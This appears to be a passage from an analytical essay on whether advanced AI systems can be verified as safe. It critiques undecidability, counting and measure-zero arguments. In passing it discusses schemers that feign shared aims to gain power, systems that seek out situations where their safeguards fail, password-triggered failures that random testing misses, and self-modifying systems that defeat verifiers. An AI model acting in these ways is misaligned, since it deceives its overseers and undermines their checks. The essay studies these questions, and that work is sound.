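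The conjecture is about atypical circuits, so unlike theorems about typical circuits, it could apply to trained networks. But the conjecture is only that explanations exist, and finding them may take far longer than checking them. An accepted explanation would also be much weaker than a proof. The verifier is allowed to accept up to 1 per cent of random circuits, while the chance that a random circuit with n = 10 has the property is around one in 10⁴⁴⁵ by the estimate above. Nearly all the random circuits it accepts could therefore lack the property.

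## Arguments from typical cases in AI safety

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Some argue that verification is undecidable, and others reply that real programs are mostly easy to check. Some pessimists argue that safe systems are too rare among all possible systems for training to find them. These arguments often use a claim about all or most systems to draw a conclusion about the one system that someone builds.

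### The argument from undecidability

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) consider a program that runs another program, T, and then does something harmful. This program causes harm if and only if T halts, so an algorithm that could tell for every program whether it will harm people would solve the halting problem. They conclude that no one can guarantee that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will be contained.

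Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, get a similar result by applying Rice's theorem to the question of whether a system's outputs always meet some standard. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they process a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. For these models, Agarwal relies instead on the NP-hardness of verifying feedforward networks.

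Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of Rice's theorem, arguing that the theorem does not settle in general whether traits such as being moral or contained are decidable. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program runs, such as whether it does recognisable harm in its first trillion steps on a given input.

Undecidability is also a property of a family of questions. If we ask whether one fixed system is safe on all inputs, the answer is either "yes" or "no", so one of two one-line programs prints the correct answer. We may not know which program does, but the halting problem doesn't show that we can't find out.

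Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program it receives as input. Then, even for one fixed system, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the system will cause harm. But preventing harm doesn't always require predicting it. In their model, harm is a specific operation, so a monitor could let the system run and stop it just before that operation. Real harm is harder to intercept, because an action that looks harmless may cause harm much later.

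Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and are confident in practice that these are not "troublesome cases". They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They also reject using only programs that are easy to verify, because they think a system that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to be too general.

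### Choosing a program and finding one

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge answered the paper when a journal published it in 2021. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that engineers study particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The response adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. In online discussions, people sometimes go further and say that nearly all useful software is in the easy class.

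This reply contains two claims that need different support. One is that engineers can choose a program that comes with a proof. This is correct however rare such programs are. If only one program in 10¹⁰⁰ had a proof of safety, someone could still write it.

Melo and colleagues describe a simple way to do this. They assume we have a judge, a program that accepts or rejects any output for a given input.

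1. Run the AI model with a time limit, so that it always stops.
2. Give its output to the judge.
3. If the judge accepts the output, release it. If the judge rejects it or the model runs out of time, release a default output that the judge is known to accept.

Every output of the combined system is acceptable to the judge, even if nobody can analyse the model inside it. But the guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, which Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks outputs one at a time can also miss harm that arises from several outputs combined. Großmann cites work in which individually safe responses together revealed harmful information.

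Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that we may be able to verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Engineers could again choose a favourable case, such as a system that can rewrite the model but not the judge, the time limit or the default output. The guarantee then holds after every change. Gumbau Mezquita counts such shields as a sacrifice of generality. They do prevent the system from making some changes to itself, but it could still learn new skills.

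The optimists' other claim is that a system produced by training will be easy to verify because most programs are. But developers choose a training procedure, not a program selected for its proof. The procedure searches a vast space of possible networks, and developers test the result afterwards. Some participants in the online discussions point out that this is roughly like generating programs at random and testing each one for safety, which few people would recommend. A trained network therefore lacks the informal arguments that help make human-written code easy to check.

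Antihydra, the unsolved six-state Turing machine, also shows that hard programs can turn up without anyone designing them to be hard, since it was found by systematic enumeration. Even if Antihydra is only unsolved and not unpredictable in principle, as CSER could answer, an unsolved program is still a problem for someone who has to decide whether to use it. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

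### From a density to one system

Suppose someone proved that a verifier which is never wrong settles almost all networks. To learn about a particular network, we would still run the verifier on it, and once we had the result, the proportion of networks it settles would add no information about that one. If the verifier produced a proof of safety, we could rely on that proof even if such proofs were extremely rare. If it gave no answer, the network would be one of the exceptions, and the verifier's success on other networks would not help.

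A success rate is more useful before the network exists, for example when a company is deciding whether to spend money on verification. We then have to treat the future network as a draw from a population in which each network has a particular probability of being drawn. Statisticians call this population a reference class, and an asymptotic density doesn't provide one. People will only build finitely many networks, and any finite set has density zero, so all of them could be exceptions.

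The choice of reference class can change the answer even to a very simple problem. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox as an example. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle.

| How we draw the chord | Probability that it is longer |
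|---|---|
| Choose both endpoints at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

All three calculations are correct. The question has no single answer until we specify how to draw the chord. The phrase "most AI systems" is ambiguous in the same way, because its meaning depends on how we select the systems.

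### How selection changes the odds

A search can often pick programs that are hard to verify even when they are rare among the candidates. Suppose one candidate in a million is hard to verify, and the search is a million times as likely to pick a given hard candidate as a given easy one. The search then picks a hard candidate about half the time, because in a group of a million, the one hard candidate has a weight of 1,000,000 and the easy ones have a combined weight of 999,999.

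More generally, let h be the share of hard candidates and s the factor by which the search favours them. By Bayes' rule, the chosen candidate is hard with probability

hs/(hs + 1 − h).

An ordinary test could favour hard candidates this strongly. Suppose the search draws candidates until one answers a series of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that all the hard candidates can do the task while the easy ones only guess. If one candidate in a million is hard, the results would be as follows.

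| Questions in the test | Factor in favour of hard candidates | Chance that the accepted candidate is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 51% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 99.9% |

The assumption that every easy candidate guesses is extreme. If one easy candidate in 10,000 can do the task, testing can raise the odds of getting a hard one by at most a factor of 10,000, however many questions are asked, so the chance of ending up with a hard one never rises above about 1 per cent. The result therefore depends on how many easy programs can do what the developers want, which we can't work out from the share of easy programs overall.

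Selection can also favour easy programs. Developers could reject any network they can't verify, or use training methods that make verification faster, such as the penalty on unstable units. If the search favoured easy candidates a thousandfold, the chance of picking a hard one would fall from one in a million to about one in a billion.

A strong preference also has no effect on candidates that the search never draws. If the search draws only 1,000 candidates, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that all of them are easy, whatever the test. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about the motives that AI systems acquire in training. The essay treats the outcome as a combination of prior probability and selection, much like Bayesian updating. It suggests that many current models did not learn certain ways of cheating that training would have rewarded,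 because they never tried them during training.

Training adjusts one network step by step rather than drawing independent candidates, so none of these figures is an estimate for real systems. To make one, we would need to know how common hard networks are among those that training can reach, and how strongly training favours them. Without that information, the rarity of hard programs is not a good reason to expect a trained system to be easy.

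### Are safe systems rare?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses a typical-case argument to support the pessimists. One of the paper's theorems is that safe ReLU networks have measure zero among all networks of a given design. This means that weights drawn at random from any ordinary continuous distribution have probability zero of producing a safe network, just as a random point in a square has probability zero of landing on a given line.

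The theorem is false as a general statement. If a network's safety margin is larger than required, any sufficiently small change to its weights leaves the margin large enough. Networks with sufficiently close weights are therefore also safe, and together they have positive measure. The proof relies on the mistaken claim that a small change to a safe network's weights can always push its margin below the required level.

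A single ReLU unit is enough for a counterexample. The unit takes one input x between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(wx + b), and it is safe if the output never exceeds 1. If we draw w and b uniformly between −1 and 1, the unit is safe unless w + b is greater than 1, so 87.5 per cent of units are safe. If we add a margin and require the output to stay within the limit for all inputs from −0.1 to 1.1, 85 per cent of units meet this stricter requirement.

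Yao's own experiment also fits badly with the claim that safe policies have measure zero. Of 50,000 random linear policies (simple rules for turning inputs into outputs), 186, or 0.372 per cent, had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1 per cent. A random sample would almost certainly contain no policies from a set of measure zero.

Some sets of networks do have measure zero under both uniform and Gaussian distributions over the weights, such as the set of networks with at least one weight of exactly zero. But this still depends on the choice of measure, and training doesn't have to follow any such distribution. The method that Xiao and colleagues used to speed up verification sets many weights to exactly zero, so it always produces networks from this set.

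Yao also argues that a typical training path will never meet a sufficiently thin set. This may be true of paths that are unrelated to the set, but training moves in directions that reduce error. The lowest point of a bowl has measure zero, but a ball released anywhere in the bowl rolls towards it. If each training step halves the network's distance to such a point, 20 steps divide that distance by about a million.

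Another of Yao's theorems counts functions. If only one yes-or-no function is safe, such as the one that always outputs 0, it makes up a tiny share of all functions, even when they take only a few inputs. That share is the probability of getting the safe function only if all functions are equally likely. A single unit with random weights computes the always-0 function far more often than that, as the comparison of trained and random networks showed.

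The result also depends on only one function being safe. If safety means answering "no" on ten particular dangerous inputs, and the other answers don't matter, then one function in 1,024 is safe, however many inputs there are.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to a related argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later. The argument is that many goals would lead a system to scheme, while few would make it behave well for its own sake. They reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general.

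Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right is wrong on most of the others, but the trained network still did well on new problems. Another experiment they describe shows that networks can fit their training examples and fail elsewhere. Researchers deliberately trained networks to do this, and those networks scored little better than chance on new data, while ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent.

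This is strong evidence that training does not choose uniformly among functions, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. The training examples directly reward correct addition, while a schemer could behave as well as an honest system throughout training. In the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*, one reader argues that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any measure not designed to favour them. The post's author replies that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The author still regards a count as some evidence, but gives it less weight the less it resembles how developers train real systems.

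### Rare systems and rare inputs

Yao also considers the objection that worst-case results may not matter in practice, as with Quicksort, whose slow cases are rare. But Yao argues that advanced AI is different, because a capable system with the wrong aims will search for the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail, so its failures will be more common than in random tests.

This is a good reason to check a system on all inputs, but it doesn't follow that the system will be among the hardest to check. Yao's proof that verification is hard builds a policy from a logical formula, so that the policy is safe exactly if the formula is always true. Looking for loopholes while it runs doesn't turn a system's network into a difficult formula. We would have more reason to expect the worst case if someone built the network to defeat the verifier, or if the system could rewrite itself for that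 purpose. Yao's theorems that safe networks are rare are also typical-case arguments, and they depend on the measure in the ways described above.

Großmann grants that the known limits on verification are worst-case results, but considers worst-case analysis appropriate for general guarantees because they have to hold in rare cases too. That standard is reasonable for a procedure that must certify any system. But a developer who needs a proof about only one system doesn't need the procedure to work on others.

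Großmann also argues that even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. This argument is about the inputs to one system. Two examples show why it matters whether the system or the input is rare. In both, people use one system ten million times, and the average number of failures is ten.

| What is rare | Chance of no failures | If there are failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every system fails on one input in a million | About 1 in 22,000 | Usually around ten |
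| One system in a million fails on every input, and the others never fail | 999,999 in a million | Ten million |

A single test would expose a system that fails on every input. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one input in a million, we would need about three million random tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble the inputs the system receives in use. These tests would give little protection against a system that fails only on a secret password, because they would almost never include the password, while an attacker who knew it could use it every time.

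Agarwal argues that no efficient method can certify every safe system over an unlimited range of inputs without sometimes certifying an unsafe one, because the method can try only finitely many inputs. The argument holds for methods that only observe a system's outputs, but a verifier can also read the weights. In Agarwal's main example, a system outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Someone who could only try inputs might never determine θ precisely enough to tell whether the system is aligned, but θ is the system's only weight, so a verifier can read it directly.

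Agarwal also tested a method that, like α,β-CROWN, uses a network's weights to calculate bounds on its output. For a small trained network with two input variables, it certified a box that contains infinitely many inputs and covers 49 per cent of the region in which the network was supposed to be safe. For boxes covering 64 per cent or more, the bounds were too loose for the method to give an answer.
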